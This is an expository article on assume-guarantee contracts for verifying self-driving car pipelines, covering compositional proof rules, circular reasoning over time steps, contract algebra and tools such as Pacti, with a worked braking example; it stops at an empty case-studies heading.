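# Assume-guarantee contracts for perception, planning and control pipelines

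## How can a self-driving pipeline be proved safe one component at a time?

Assume-guarantee reasoning is a way to prove that a system behaves correctly without analysing all its parts together. An engineer writes down what one component assumes about everything around it, then proves that the component guarantees a certain result whenever those assumptions hold. A second proof, or other evidence, must then show that the rest of the system satisfies the assumptions. Computer scientists developed the method for concurrent programs, in which several processes run side by side and exchange messages. Researchers have since applied it to machines steered by neural networks, including taxiing aircraft and self-driving cars.

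The conventional self-driving car suits the method because its software is already divided into components. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) record the surroundings. A perception component, usually a deep neural network, turns the recordings into estimates such as the distance to the car ahead or the colour of a traffic light. A planning component uses these estimates to choose a manoeuvre, and a control component converts the manoeuvre into steering, throttle and brake commands. The car's movement then changes what the sensors record next, so the pipeline is a loop, and an error at one moment can put the car in a place where the next images are harder to interpret.

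In this literature, a component is any part with defined inputs and outputs, and its environment is everything outside it, including the other components. The planner's environment, for example, includes both the perception network and the road.

### Why not verify the whole car at once?

The direct way to prove a pipeline safe would be to model the entire loop and check it exhaustively. Model checkers do this for small systems by exploring every state a design can reach and reporting any that break the requirement. Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu (2013) explain in *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* that the size of a concurrent system is the product of the sizes of its components, so the computation needed for an exhaustive check grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Three components with a thousand states each have three thousand states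 in total when checked separately, but up to a billion when checked together. This problem is called state explosion, and it also occurs in ordinary software with no learned components.

A neural network in the loop makes verifying the whole system much harder. In *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018) call the task "likely intractable". They give the example of a colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels, which can take 256^(1000×600×3) different values, a number with more than four million digits. The network that reads such images may have millions of parameters. According to *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023), tools that verify networks can handle only those of modest size and cover only part of the input space.

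A faster computer would ease the state explosion, but a verifier would still lack a specification for the perception network and a model of the street. Perception networks learn from labelled examples, and typically nobody has written a formal requirement to check them against. It is hard to state "contains a pedestrian", for example, as a condition on pixel values. Verifying the network inside its control loop would also require a mathematical model of how every street, in every light and weather, turns into pixels, and the 2023 paper treats such a model as out of reach.

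Simulating the whole car avoids some of these problems, but it can find failures without proving that none remain. In *ScenicProver*, Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) present a tool for verifying such systems piece by piece, and they note that any change to the system invalidates the earlier tests. This is a practical problem because developers often retrain perception networks. With a separate contract for each component, only the component that changed needs new evidence.

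### Traces, safety and liveness

A proof requires an exact statement of what the car must do, expressed in terms of traces. A trace is one recorded or possible run of the system, written as the sequence of values its variables take. For example, the car is 60 m from an obstacle and moving at 20 m/s, a tenth of a second later it is 58 m away, and so on. A property is a set of acceptable traces, and a system has the property if every trace it can produce is in that set.

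Leslie Lamport distinguished safety properties from liveness properties in 1977, and *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) set out formal definitions of both. A safety property requires that some "bad thing" never happens. Formally, every trace that violates the property has a finite prefix that no continuation can make acceptable. "The car never touches an obstacle" is a safety property, since contact happens at an identifiable moment and nothing afterwards undoes it. A liveness property requires that some "good thing" eventually happens. Formally, every finite sequence of states can be extended into an acceptable trace. "The car eventually reaches its destination" is a liveness property, since the car may still arrive however long it has sat in traffic. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

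A requirement can be worded like a liveness property but actually be a safety property. In their 2018 paper, Păsăreanu and colleagues require that whenever the traffic light is red, the car's velocity eventually becomes zero, within three seconds. "Eventually" suggests liveness, but the deadline makes this a safety property, because if the car has not stopped within three seconds, the requirement has already been violated.

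*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) surveyed 104 papers on the control, verification and run-time assurance of physical machines run by software, and found that safety was the most common guarantee. A safety guarantee is not enough by itself, since a car that never leaves the garage meets every collision requirement. Vin and colleagues address this in a contract for a drone that flies along a wall, which requires the drone to keep a minimum clearance and to move closer whenever it is far enough away.

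### The basic rule

A contract is a pair (A, G), where A is an assumption about the environment and G is a guarantee that the component delivers if A holds. A trace satisfies the contract if G holds on it or A fails on it.

To get from contracts to a claim about the whole car, verifiers use a triple, ⟨A, M, P⟩. It lists an assumption A about the environment, the component M that relies on it, and the property P that should follow. The triple is true when every system that contains M and satisfies A also satisfies P. If A is simply "true", M needs no help, and ⟨true, M, P⟩ means that M has the property wherever an engineer installs it. The notation M1 ∥ M2 stands for the two components connected and running together. The simplest proof rule is then:

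> ⟨A, M1, P⟩
> ⟨true, M2, A⟩
> therefore ⟨true, M1 ∥ M2, P⟩

In words: if M1 meets P under the assumption A, and M2 always meets A, then M1 and M2 together meet P.

The rule is sound, meaning that true premises never lead to a false conclusion. By the premise about M2, every system that contains M2 satisfies A, so M1 ∥ M2 satisfies A. By the premise about M1, any system that contains M1 and satisfies A also satisfies P, so M1 ∥ M2 satisfies P. This avoids building or exploring the combined state space of M1 ∥ M2.

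Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu show that the rule is also complete, meaning that whenever the connected system has the property, some A makes both premises true. Their proof uses M2 itself as the assumption, which is legitimate but useless because an assumption as large as M2 brings back the original problem. A useful A must be much smaller than M2, loose enough that M2 always meets it, and tight enough that M1 can achieve P with it. The rule doesn't show how to find such an A, and Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu call the search by hand "highly non-trivial".

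Someone must then discharge the assumption by showing that it is true of M2, which is the hard part for a perception network. The 2023 paper by Păsăreanu and colleagues concerns an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway from camera images, and the property is that it stays on the taxiway. They put the controller and the aircraft's dynamics in M1 and analysed that half with a model checker. They put the camera and the network in M2, judged a formal check of it infeasible because of the size and missing models described above, and proposed monitoring the assumption during operation instead. Another option is to collect data. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes contracts for perception modules and validates their accuracy empirically on recorded inputs and outputs. Such evidence leaves some doubt about A, and therefore about the rule's conclusion.

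With decomposition, someone must still establish a claim about the network, but that claim shrinks from "the car is safe with this network in it" to something like "the distance estimate is never off by more than 3 m", which a test team can check against measured distances.

The rule also requires that M2's guarantee not depend on M1. If the perception network were accurate only while the planner kept the car's speed low, each would rely on the other, and the proof would need a different rule with extra conditions.

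The ideas behind the rule predate self-driving cars. *How can we reason about software?* (Leroy, 2021), a lecture on the birth of program logics, starts from three papers, by Alan Turing in 1949, Robert Floyd in 1967 and Tony Hoare in 1969. In *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, Hoare wrote P{Q}R to mean that if P is true before program Q starts, R will be true when it finishes. His rule of composition joins two such statements: if the first part's proven result is exactly the second part's precondition, running the two in sequence delivers the second part's result. Hoare also saw that a programmer could replace any subroutine with another that meets the same criterion of correctness. In the 1980s Bertrand Meyer turned this into a design practice called "design by contract", in which the caller must meet a routine's precondition and the routine must then deliver a specified result.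 Hoare's rules assume that one step ends before the next begins, and he listed parallel execution among the matters he had not covered. The components of a driving pipeline all run at once and never finish. For such processes, Jayadev Misra and Mani Chandy published a proof method in 1981 in which each process's guarantee rests on stated assumptions about the others.

### A worked example: braking for an obstacle

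A car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) toward a stationary obstacle. The property P is that the car never touches the obstacle. Three contracts are available.

- Perception: whenever the obstacle is within 60 m, a frame arrives every 0.1 s with an estimate of the distance that is correct to within 3 m.
- Planner: if a frame's estimate is 50 m or less, the planner commands full braking.
- Brakes: if the planner commands full braking, the car decelerates at 6 m/s² or more, starting at most 0.5 s after the frame.

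Vin and colleagues' running example, an automatic emergency braking system, has the same structure, with an error bound for perception, a danger threshold for control and a minimum loss of speed for the actuator.

The question is whether braking that starts at an estimated 50 m always ends short of the obstacle. Four things use up the distance.

| Distance used | Where it comes from | Contract that supplies it |
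|---|---|---|
| 3 m | The estimate may be 3 m too long | Perception, error bound |
| 2 m | 0.1 s between frames at 20 m/s | Perception, frame interval |
| 10 m | 0.5 s of delay at 20 m/s | Brakes, delay |
| 33.3 m | 20² / (2 × 6), the distance to stop from 20 m/s at 6 m/s² | Brakes, deceleration |
| 48.3 m | Total | |

The planner's contract supplies the 50 m from which the total is subtracted, and adds no term to that total. The car stops with 1.7 m to spare.

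The worst case is an estimate that is always 3 m too long. When the car is 47.1 m from the obstacle, the estimate is 50.1 m, so the planner does nothing. By the next frame the car has moved 2 m closer, the estimate is 48.1 m, and the planner commands full braking. The car is then 45.1 m away and covers 10 m before the brakes reach 6 m/s². That leaves 35.1 m, and the car needs 33.3 m to stop. In every trace that obeys the contracts, a frame taken at 47 m or nearer gives an estimate of 50 m or less, so the planner commands full braking. Because the car moves only 2 m between frames, it is still more than 45 m away at the first such frame, which leaves enough room to stop, and every later frame repeats the command. An estimate that is too short only makes the car brake earlier.

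In the rule, M1 is the planner, the brakes and the moving car, and M2 is the camera and the perception network. The assumption A is the perception contract's guarantee. The sum in the table proves ⟨A, M1, P⟩ without using pixels or network weights. We still have to prove ⟨true, M2, A⟩, the claim that this camera and network stay within 3 m at ten frames a second.

The 1.7 m of slack allows a range of choices for A. The proof still holds with an error bound of 4.6 m, which gives a total of 49.9 m, but it fails at 5 m, where the total is 50.3 m. Any bound between the network's true worst error and about 4.6 m will therefore work. If a team found that its network's error reached 4 m, it could loosen the perception contract without changing the planner or the brakes.

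Each contract also needs its own kind of evidence. In the emergency braking study, Vin and colleagues proved the control contract outright, since it concerns only code and does not depend on the weather or the road. They treated the actuator's deceleration as measurable by outside testing. Perception needed the most work. Sensor makers' accuracy specifications covered some conditions, and simulation covered the rest.

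### What the example leaves out

The sum is correct, and a car that relied on it could still hit the obstacle, because the contracts leave several conditions unstated.

The 6 m/s² braking figure assumes a dry road. If a wet road allows only 5 m/s², braking takes 40 m, the total distance rises to 55 m, and in the worst case the car reaches the obstacle at about 7 m/s. The obstacle must also stay still. The worst-case manoeuvre lasts about 3.9 s from the last frame that fails to trigger braking, and in that time an obstacle moving toward the car at 0.5 m/s covers nearly 2 m, which is more than the slack. The obstacle must also be there early enough. If a crate falls off a lorry 30 m ahead, none of the three contracts is broken, but the car needs 43.3 m to stop even if it detects the crate at once. Li and colleagues found that this last kind of condition is common, with the safety guarantees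 in their survey often holding only from particular starting states.

The 3 m bound also doesn't specify lighting conditions. A network trained on daytime images may keep within 3 m at noon and miss the obstacle at night. Makers of simpler sensors do state such limits. In the emergency braking example, the laser sensor's accuracy guarantee does not hold in rain and snow, the radar's applies only if the car in front is wide enough, and the learned camera system has no guarantee. Li and colleagues extracted 423 assumptions from 104 papers, and those about sensing and perception were often underspecified. For the braking example, the perception contract would have to specify the lighting, weather and kinds of obstacle for which the 3 m bound holds before anyone could test it.

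## When may two components each rely on the other's promise?

The basic rule requires M2 to satisfy M1's assumption without assuming anything about M1, and in driving pipelines M2 often cannot. Suppose a camera and its network (M2) estimate the car's speed to within 1 m/s, but only while the car stays below 20 m/s, because faster motion blurs the images. The speed controller and the car it drives (M1) stay below 20 m/s, but only if the speed estimate is accurate. Each component's guarantee is the other's assumption, so an engineer cannot establish either assumption without relying on the other.

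### Why the obvious rule fails

Write G1 for "the car is below 20 m/s" and G2 for "the estimate is within 1 m/s of the true speed". The tempting rule is:

> ⟨G2, M1, G1⟩
> ⟨G1, M2, G2⟩
> therefore ⟨true, M1 ∥ M2, G1 and G2⟩

This rule is unsound because both premises can be true while both guarantees are false. For example, a trace in which the car travels at 30 m/s while the estimate stays at 15 m/s satisfies the perception contract, because the car is above 20 m/s, and the controller's contract, because the estimate is wrong.

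Suppose two components copy each other's output with no delay, so that x = y and y = x. Each satisfies "if the other outputs 1, this one does too", so a rule that lets each rely on the other's promise concludes that both output 1. But both can output 0 forever, since x = y = 0 also solves the equations. Maier (2003), in *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules Cannot Be Sound and Complete*, gives an even simpler case, in which two components restrict nothing and both guarantees are the same property P. Since "if P, then P" is true for any P, the rule would prove any property.

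Adding a delay does not make the rule sound when the guarantees contain "eventually". *Formal Verification of McMillan's Compositional Assume-Guarantee Rule* (Rushby, 2001) gives an example in which x and y both start at 0. One component waits until y is 1 and then sets x to 1, and the other waits until x is 1 and then sets y to 1. Both premises are true, because if either variable eventually becomes 1, so does the other. But the components can wait for each other forever, leaving both variables at 0.

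The mistake is easy to make outside textbooks. *Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* (Alberdingk Thijm, Beckett and colleagues, 2023) identifies it in a natural way of checking computer networks. Each router picks its routes from those its neighbours announce, so an engineer might describe the routes expected at every router and then test each router against its neighbours' descriptions. The descriptions can pass every test and still leave out routes that the network settles on. The paper fixes this by making the descriptions depend on time. The resulting tool verified a 2,000-node network in 2.37 minutes on a 96-core machine, whereas checking an 80-node network all at once timed out after two hours.

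### The repair: rely only on the past

The repair divides time into steps, numbered from 0, and lets each guarantee at step t depend only on what the other component did before t. The literature writes this with an operator called "constrains": "q constrains p" means that p holds at each step t if q held at every step before t. At step 0 there are no earlier steps, so p must hold at the start without any help. The repaired rule, which Rushby credits to Ken McMillan, is:

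> ⟨H, M1, G2 constrains G1⟩
> ⟨H, M2, G1 constrains G2⟩
> therefore ⟨H, M1 ∥ M2, always (G1 and G2)⟩

H is any further assumption about the outside world, such as a flat road, and it can simply be "true".

The proof is by induction over time. Suppose a guarantee fails on some trace, and let k be the first step at which either one fails. If k is 0, this contradicts the premises, which require both guarantees to hold unconditionally at step 0. If k is later and G1 fails, then G2 held at every step before k, so the premise about M1 makes G1 hold at k, which is a contradiction. The same argument covers G2, so neither guarantee can fail. Rushby checked this argument with PVS, a program that verifies proofs mechanically. The final proof took only a few lines, although his first attempt was long and he reports that other groups had apparently spent months on a similar effort without success.

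In the car example, each step lasts 0.1 s and the car gains at most 0.3 m/s per step at full throttle. The controller cuts the throttle whenever the estimate is 18 m/s or more, which stops the speed from rising on a flat road. Suppose every estimate before step t was within 1 m/s of the true speed. Then an estimate below 18 meant a true speed below 19, which can rise to at most 19.3 by the next step. So a car that starts below 20 m/s is still below 20 m/s at step t, which proves the premise about M1.

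The premise about M2 is harder to establish, because the blur in a frame depends on the speed at that moment, not one step earlier. *Circular Compositional Reasoning about Liveness* (McMillan, 1999) allows for this. The engineer puts the guarantees in an order with no infinite descending chain, and the proof of a guarantee at step t may also use guarantees lower in the order at step t. Here the speed guarantee is lower in the order. Estimates up to step t−1 keep the speed at t below 20 m/s, which makes the estimate at t accurate. The rule does not let two guarantees rely on each other within the same step, which was the problem with the two copying components.

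The condition on step 0 also matters on the road. If a driver switches the system on at 25 m/s, G1 is false at the start. The estimate may then be wrong, which may keep the controller from slowing the car, and neither contract guarantees that the car will leave this state.

Circular dependence also occurs in real hardware. Rushby's example is the Time-Triggered Architecture, a design for fault-tolerant real-time systems. Its computers use a list of which computers are working to keep their clocks synchronised, and they need synchronised clocks to maintain that list. Synchronisation in round t depends on the list from round t−1, which depends on synchronisation in round t−2, so the dependence is not circular when traced through time.

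### How the rule developed

Namjoshi and Trefler, in *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning Methods* (2010), trace the approach to Misra and Chandy's 1981 method and to Cliff Jones's Oxford dissertation of the same year on interference between programs. Both works extended proof methods from the 1970s that did not treat processes separately. Misra and Chandy's method already had the one-step offset, in which a process must meet its guarantee up to the current step as long as its environment met the assumption up to the step before. Jones's method, now known as rely-guarantee, is for programs that share variables. It adds two conditions to Hoare's precondition and result. A rely condition limits the changes other programs may make to the shared variables, and a guarantee condition limits the changes the program itself makes.

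Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport then wrote a specification of this kind as an implication in *Composing Specifications* (1993), "if the environment satisfies E, the system satisfies M". They later found this too weak, and *Conjoining Specifications* (1995) instead required M to stay true at least one step longer than E.

The contract definition given earlier is also a plain implication, so the difference affects it. Suppose the speed estimate goes wrong at step 5, while the car is doing 15 m/s, and the misled controller lets the car exceed 20 m/s at step 9. The perception contract's assumption then fails, so the trace satisfies the plain implication even though perception failed first and caused the speeding. Under the 1995 condition, the error at step 5 is a violation. The plain definition is enough for the basic rule, but a circular proof needs the stricter one.

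### Why liveness needs more

The induction works for safety properties because every violation happens at an identifiable step, so there is always a first one. Abadi and Lamport give the example of two processes that start at 0 and repeatedly copy each other's variable. The contracts alone imply that both variables are always 0, since whichever process first changed its variable would break its guarantee before its assumption had failed. They do not imply that both variables eventually equal 1, which is false because both stay at 0. Abadi and Lamport call such violations "sins of omission that do not occur at any particular instant".

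Researchers therefore handled liveness more cautiously at first. According to *Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information* (2015), Amir Pnueli proposed a method that proves liveness by induction over an order, and Eugene Stark gave a rule for liveness properties without circular dependencies. McMillan's 1999 paper dealt with the circular case.

McMillan's example is a processor that runs instructions out of order. An instruction must wait for operands that other instructions produce, so "every operand eventually arrives" depends on "every instruction eventually finishes", and vice versa. The proof breaks this circle by induction on the time at which an instruction enters the processor. The instruction that produces an operand always enters at least one time unit before the instruction that needs it. To prove that operands arrive for an instruction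 entering at time t, it is therefore enough to assume that every instruction that entered by t−1 eventually finishes. The dependence runs back to ever earlier instructions and must stop. Rushby's deadlock has no such order, because each component waits for the other with no earlier event to start from. McMillan's tool reduced the processor proof to five model-checking problems with at most 20 state variables each and solved them in 3.2 seconds on a 1990s desktop processor. The result covers any number of registers and execution units.

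A driving pipeline could have the same structure. Suppose the planner waits for a list of detected objects, while the perception network waits for the planner's route to examine the part of the image along it in detail. If each needs the other's output for the current frame, neither can proceed, but if perception uses the route from the previous frame, the induction is valid.

### What circular rules cannot prove

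McMillan's rule is sound, but it cannot prove some true properties. Namjoshi and Trefler (2000), in *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning*, give an example with two processes that pass four tokens around a circle. Each process has a left hand and a right hand, and all four hands start full. At every step each token moves to the next hand, so every hand stays full. Suppose we want to prove only that both left hands are always full. The left hand of process 1 receives its token from the right hand of process 2, and neither guarantee covers right hands, so the rule's premises fail even though the property is true.

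Their remedy lets each component also guarantee a helper fact, written h1 or h2:

> ⟨H, M1, (h2 and G2) constrains (h1 and (h2 implies G1))⟩
> ⟨H, M2, (h1 and G1) constrains (h2 and (h1 implies G2))⟩
> therefore ⟨H, M1 ∥ M2, always (G1 and G2)⟩

At each step, both helpers follow from earlier steps alone, so each main guarantee may use the other component's helper at the same step. For the jugglers, each helper is "my right hand is full". Namjoshi and Trefler proved this rule sound and complete, with the helpers in place of the basic rule's A. If H involves only variables that the two components share, the helpers need only those variables. The completeness proof has the same weakness as the one for the basic rule, because it uses a component's entire visible behaviour as the helper.

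They also showed that any proof by their circular rule can be converted into a proof by the basic non-circular rule, using the whole conditional statement about M1 ("h2 and G2 constrains...") as the intermediate assumption. The circular form is therefore mainly a convenience, since it matches the back-and-forth way designers think about components that exchange messages.

Maier's 2003 theorem appears to contradict the completeness result. Maier proved that no circular rule can be sound, complete and compositional at once, provided the systems under study are varied enough, which ordinary sets of traces are. He starts from the naive circular rule and asks what side condition, an extra check required before using the rule, would make it safe. Soundness means the same as for the basic rule, with the side condition added to the premises. A rule is complete, in his sense, if the side condition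 holds whenever the premises and conclusion do, so it never blocks a correct use. A rule is compositional if nobody has to examine both components together. This means the premises must not mention M1 ∥ M2, and the side condition must be a logical combination of checks that each involve at most one component, along with the properties.

No side condition made up of a fixed number of separate checks, each with finitely many possible results, can make the naive circular rule accept every true case and reject every false one. To see why, suppose there is an infinite family of components, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, in which component i either outputs 0 forever or switches to 1 for good at step i. Connecting two components leaves only the traces that both allow. Two different members share only the all-zero trace, so "the output is always 0" is true of the pair. Two copies of the same member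 can switch together, so it is false of them. The naive premises hold in both cases, since each amounts to "if the output is always 0, it is always 0", so the side condition has to distinguish the two cases. But the family is infinite and the checks have only finitely many combinations of results, so some two different members give identical results. The side condition then treats that pair the same as two copies of one member, and is wrong about one of the two cases.

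Namjoshi and Trefler's rule avoids this because their notion of completeness lets the prover add auxiliary assertions. It requires only that some choice of these assertions makes the proof work, whereas Maier's requires a rule to accept every correct use of the properties already given. In the switching family, an auxiliary assertion can state the step at which a component may switch, which no finite set of yes-or-no checks can convey. Maier himself notes that a sound, compositional circular rule that is complete in Namjoshi and Trefler's sense must use auxiliary assertions. This makes the proof harder to find, whether for a person or an algorithm.

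### What to check in a real pipeline

The most important check is for zero-delay loops, in which each of several guarantees at step t depends on another at the same step. One way to look for them, based on McMillan's method, is to draw a graph with one node for each guarantee and an arrow from each guarantee to every other whose proof uses it, then mark the arrows that use only earlier steps. If there are finitely many guarantees, every closed loop must contain at least one marked arrow. The arrows must represent physical effects as well as messages, because the car's speed, for example, blurs the current image without any software passing a value. A zero-delay loop can also leave the model with no traces, which makes every property trivially true. This happens, for instance, if two components feed each other and one copies its input while the other inverts it.

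A software update can create such a loop without changing the wording of any contract. For example, if a new version of perception waits for the current frame's route instead of reading the previous one, the old proof no longer applies. One safeguard is to build at least one component in each loop as a Moore machine, whose output depends only on its stored state, so that a new input can affect the output only from the next step. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026) starts from the resemblance between Moore machines and assume-guarantee reasoning. "The next step" is an idealisation when modules run at different rates and messages arrive late, so the engineer also has to confirm that the marked arrows correspond to delays in the running software.

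## How are contracts combined, and which tools do it?

The proof rules above establish one property of two connected components. An engineer who assembles a car from several suppliers' parts also needs to know what the whole assembly guarantees, whether a new brake unit can replace the old one, and what to require of a part that nobody has built yet. The engineer can work these out with the algebra of contracts, which consists of operations on the contracts themselves. Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007) developed an early version within SPEEDS, a European research project, and *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018) later brought the variants under one general theory.

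### Contracts as sets of traces

The theory represents a component M as the set of traces it can produce, an assumption A as the set of traces on which the environment behaves as assumed, and a guarantee G as the set of traces on which the promised result holds. Connecting two components means intersecting their sets, because a run of the pair must be possible for both. M implements the contract (A, G) if every trace in both M and A is also in G, that is, if M ∩ A ⊆ G. This is equivalent to M ⊆ G ∪ ¬A, where ¬A is the set of traces outside A.

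Two contracts can therefore look different but have the same implementations. One brake contract might assume a dry road and guarantee a deceleration of 6 m/s². Another might also assume a dry road, but guarantee 6 m/s² on dry roads and allow any deceleration on wet ones. The same brakes implement both. Saturation removes the difference by replacing G with G ∪ ¬A, which means "A implies G". The formulas below are for saturated contracts.

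A saturated contract is consistent if G is not empty, meaning some component can implement it. It is compatible if A is not empty, meaning some environment suits it. Contract 1 refines contract 2 if A1 ⊇ A2 and G1 ⊆ G2. For example, a contract that guarantees braking of at least 7 m/s² refines one that guarantees at least 6 m/s² under the same assumption. If the first contract holds only above freezing and the second also covers frost, the first doesn't refine the second because it assumes more.

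### Composition

Composition gives the contract of two connected components:

> G = G1 ∩ G2
> A = (A1 ∩ A2) ∪ ¬(G1 ∩ G2)

The combined contract guarantees everything the two components guarantee. Its assumption about their environment can be weaker than both components' assumptions together, A1 ∩ A2, because each component may already supply what the other assumes.

In the braking example, M1 (the planner, the brakes and the moving car) assumes accurate distance estimates. Suppose that M2 (the camera and perception network) guarantees them in daylight. A1 ∩ A2 would require the environment to provide both daylight and accurate estimates, but the environment doesn't produce the estimates. The extra term, ¬(G1 ∩ G2), adds every trace on which a component breaks its contract. These include daylight traces with bad estimates, which now count as perception failures rather than failures of the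 environment. A therefore contains every daylight trace, and the pair needs only daylight as long as both components keep their contracts. Composition is said to weaken the assumption because a larger set of traces is a weaker assumption.

The formula is sound for circular reasoning, but it doesn't prove that the circular assumptions hold. In the earlier speed example, where the controller and the perception network rely on each other, composing the two plain contracts gives the assumption "the car is below 20 m/s or the estimate is accurate", under which both guarantees hold. The bad trace, with the car at 30 m/s and the estimate at 15 m/s, violates this assumption, so the formula avoids the unsound rule's mistake. But no component outside the loop can guarantee the assumption, because it describes the behavior of the controller and the network themselves, so the engineer still needs the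 argument by induction over time steps.

The same extra term weakens the compatibility test. Suppose one component assumes a dry road and the other a wet one. No trace satisfies both assumptions, but the composed assumption also contains the traces on which a component breaks its contract. It is therefore usually not empty, and the pair passes the test.

### Conjunction and merging

Engineers often write several contracts for one component, each covering a different concern. Suppose one perception contract promises the 3 m error bound in daylight, and another promises ten frames a second while the computer stays cool. Two operators combine them:

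| Operator | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | A1 ∪ A2 | G1 ∩ G2 |
| Merging | A1 ∩ A2 | (G1 ∩ G2) ∪ ¬(A1 ∩ A2) |

The conjunction applies each guarantee under its own assumption, so a cool computer must still deliver ten frames a second at night. The merged contract requires both guarantees when it is daylight and the computer is cool, and requires nothing otherwise. It is the weaker contract and suits an analysis that needs both concerns to hold at once.

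### The quotient: what must the missing part promise?

The quotient works backwards from the requirement. Given a contract (A, G) for the whole system and a contract (A1, G1) for the parts that already exist, it is the least demanding contract for the missing part that still makes the system meet its requirement:

> assumption: A ∩ G1
> guarantee: (G ∩ A1) ∪ ¬(A ∩ G1)

The missing part may assume that the system's assumption and the existing parts' guarantees hold. It must then ensure that the system's guarantee and the existing parts' assumption hold.

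Suppose the braking example has its perception and planner contracts, but no one has chosen the brakes. The requirement is still that the car, travelling at 20 m/s, never touches the stationary obstacle. The earlier calculation showed that the car is more than 45 m away when the planner commands full braking. If the brakes respond after τ seconds and then decelerate at a m/s², the car covers 20τ metres before they act and 20²/(2a) = 200/a metres afterwards. The brakes must therefore promise:

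> 20τ + 200/a ≤ 45

The original brakes, with τ = 0.5 and a = 6, use 43.3 m and satisfy this. A supplier could also satisfy it with brakes that respond in 1 s and decelerate at 8 m/s² or more. If the brakes respond in 0.25 s, they need only 5 m/s², the deceleration on the wet road where the original design hit the obstacle. No deceleration can make up for a delay of 2.25 s, because by then the car has covered the whole 45 m.

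The inequality covers only brakes with a fixed delay followed by constant deceleration. The quotient is a set of traces, and it also allows brakes whose force builds up gradually, as long as the car stops in time. The planner's team can give a supplier this condition without disclosing how perception or planning works.

### What sets of traces leave out

Some requirements concern many traces at once. Suppose the mean braking delay must stay below 0.3 s. A single run with a delay of 0.5 s is acceptable if the other runs are fast enough, so no set of acceptable traces can express the requirement. *Hypercontracts* (Incer, Benveniste and colleagues, 2021) puts mean response time, reliability and security in this class. Its main example is non-interference, which forbids a system's public output from depending on a secret input. A component that always outputs 0 and one that always outputs 1 both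 meet this requirement. Any set of traces that admits both also admits a component that copies the secret to the output, because the set must contain "secret 0, output 0" and "secret 1, output 1".

A hypercontract uses sets of components instead of sets of traces. It specifies which environments a component may face and which complete systems are acceptable. A component implements it if connecting the component to any of those environments produces an acceptable system. Such sets can be hard to write down, so the paper also gives a finite description for requirements that still hold when a component loses some of its behaviours. This covers non-interference but not a limit on mean delay, because removing a component's fast runs raises its mean.

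The set-of-traces theory also doesn't specify which component controls which variable. A component with no traces implements every contract, since the empty set lies inside any G. Similarly, a model of the brakes that has no wet-road traces implements a contract that covers wet roads, although the brakes don't control the weather. Interface theories address this by treating a specification as a game in which the environment chooses inputs and the component chooses outputs. An implementation must then accept every input that its specification accepts. According to Incer and colleagues, interface theories generally have the most efficient algorithms, but engineers in industry find explicit assumptions and guarantees more natural. Translating contracts into interfaces allows faster algorithms, but the results can't be traced back to the assumptions and guarantees that the engineer wrote.

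In *Reasoning with Deep Contracts*, Nuzzo (2024) argues that existing contract frameworks also capture uncertainty poorly, which often leads to over-design. His group has developed stochastic contracts in response.

### What the tools accept, decide and compute

Most contract tools decide whether a design is correct without computing the contract of the assembled system. In the braking example, such a tool would search for a trace on which all three component contracts hold but the car still touches the obstacle. If none exists, the component contracts together refine the requirement.

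| Tool | Accepts | Decides | Computes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCRA | Linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic | Whether component contracts refine the system's contract | Little beyond the verdict |
| AGREE | A synchronous language, in which components advance in common time steps | The same, level by level through a design | Little beyond the verdict |
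| CHASE | A formal specification language | Whether requirements are correct and complete, and whether one refines another | Little beyond the verdict |
| Pacti | Linear inequalities | Whether one contract refines another | The composed contract, merged contracts and quotients |

Engineers have applied AGREE to aircraft. Pacti is the newest of the four tools. Its developers argue in *Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023) and *Early Design Exploration of Aerospace Systems Using Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Rouquette, Pinto and Incer, 2024) that an explicit contract is more useful than a yes or no, because an engineer can see why a design fails and how much margin remains. The three older tools can express behaviour over time directly, but Pacti's linear inequalities can do so only if the engineer adds a variable for each time step.

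The composition formula, applied literally, produces contracts that get longer with every operation and include variables hidden inside the system. Pacti simplifies these contracts. Suppose the first component assumes that its input i is at most 2 and guarantees an output o no larger than i. The second assumes that o is at most 1 and guarantees an output p no larger than o. Pacti returns a contract that omits o, assumes i ≤ 1 and guarantees p ≤ i.

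The simplified contract is looser than the exact one. For example, Pacti's contract excludes the input i = 1.5 because the first component might output 1.5, even though it might also output 0.5, which the second component accepts. Incer and colleagues justify this by noting that a system that meets the exact contract also meets any looser one. For a quotient, Pacti adjusts in the other direction, so its contract for the missing part may be stricter than necessary.

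### Pacti's restrictions

Every constraint must be a linear inequality, so it can't contain a product of two variables. The braking term 200/a is not linear in a, but if the supplier states the stopping distance s = 200/a, the constraint becomes 20τ + s ≤ 45, which is linear. If the car's speed v could also vary, vτ would be a product of two variables, and the engineer would have to fix the speed and repeat the calculation for each value.

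Rouquette and colleagues had this problem with an aircraft fuel system, where the heat that fuel carries depends on its flow rate multiplied by its temperature. They treated the temperatures as variables, fixed the flow rates, and repeated the analysis over a grid of flow rates, three altitudes and four thrust levels. Each contract is valid only for its fixed values, so the results don't cover flow rates between the grid points. With a fixed heat exchanger, no single combination of fuel and air flow worked across all the flight conditions they tried, but with a controlled heat exchanger, two pump settings seemed to be enough.

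Pacti also restricts how components connect. An assumption may mention only a component's inputs, and two components may not set the same output. Pacti cannot compose two components that feed each other if both make assumptions about those inputs. This rules out the loop between speed and blur, so an engineer would have to unroll it into time steps first.

The order of composition can matter because Pacti drops any output that one component in a pair feeds to the other. For example, composing perception with the planner removes the distance estimate, so a dashboard added later can't use it.

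### Case studies and run times

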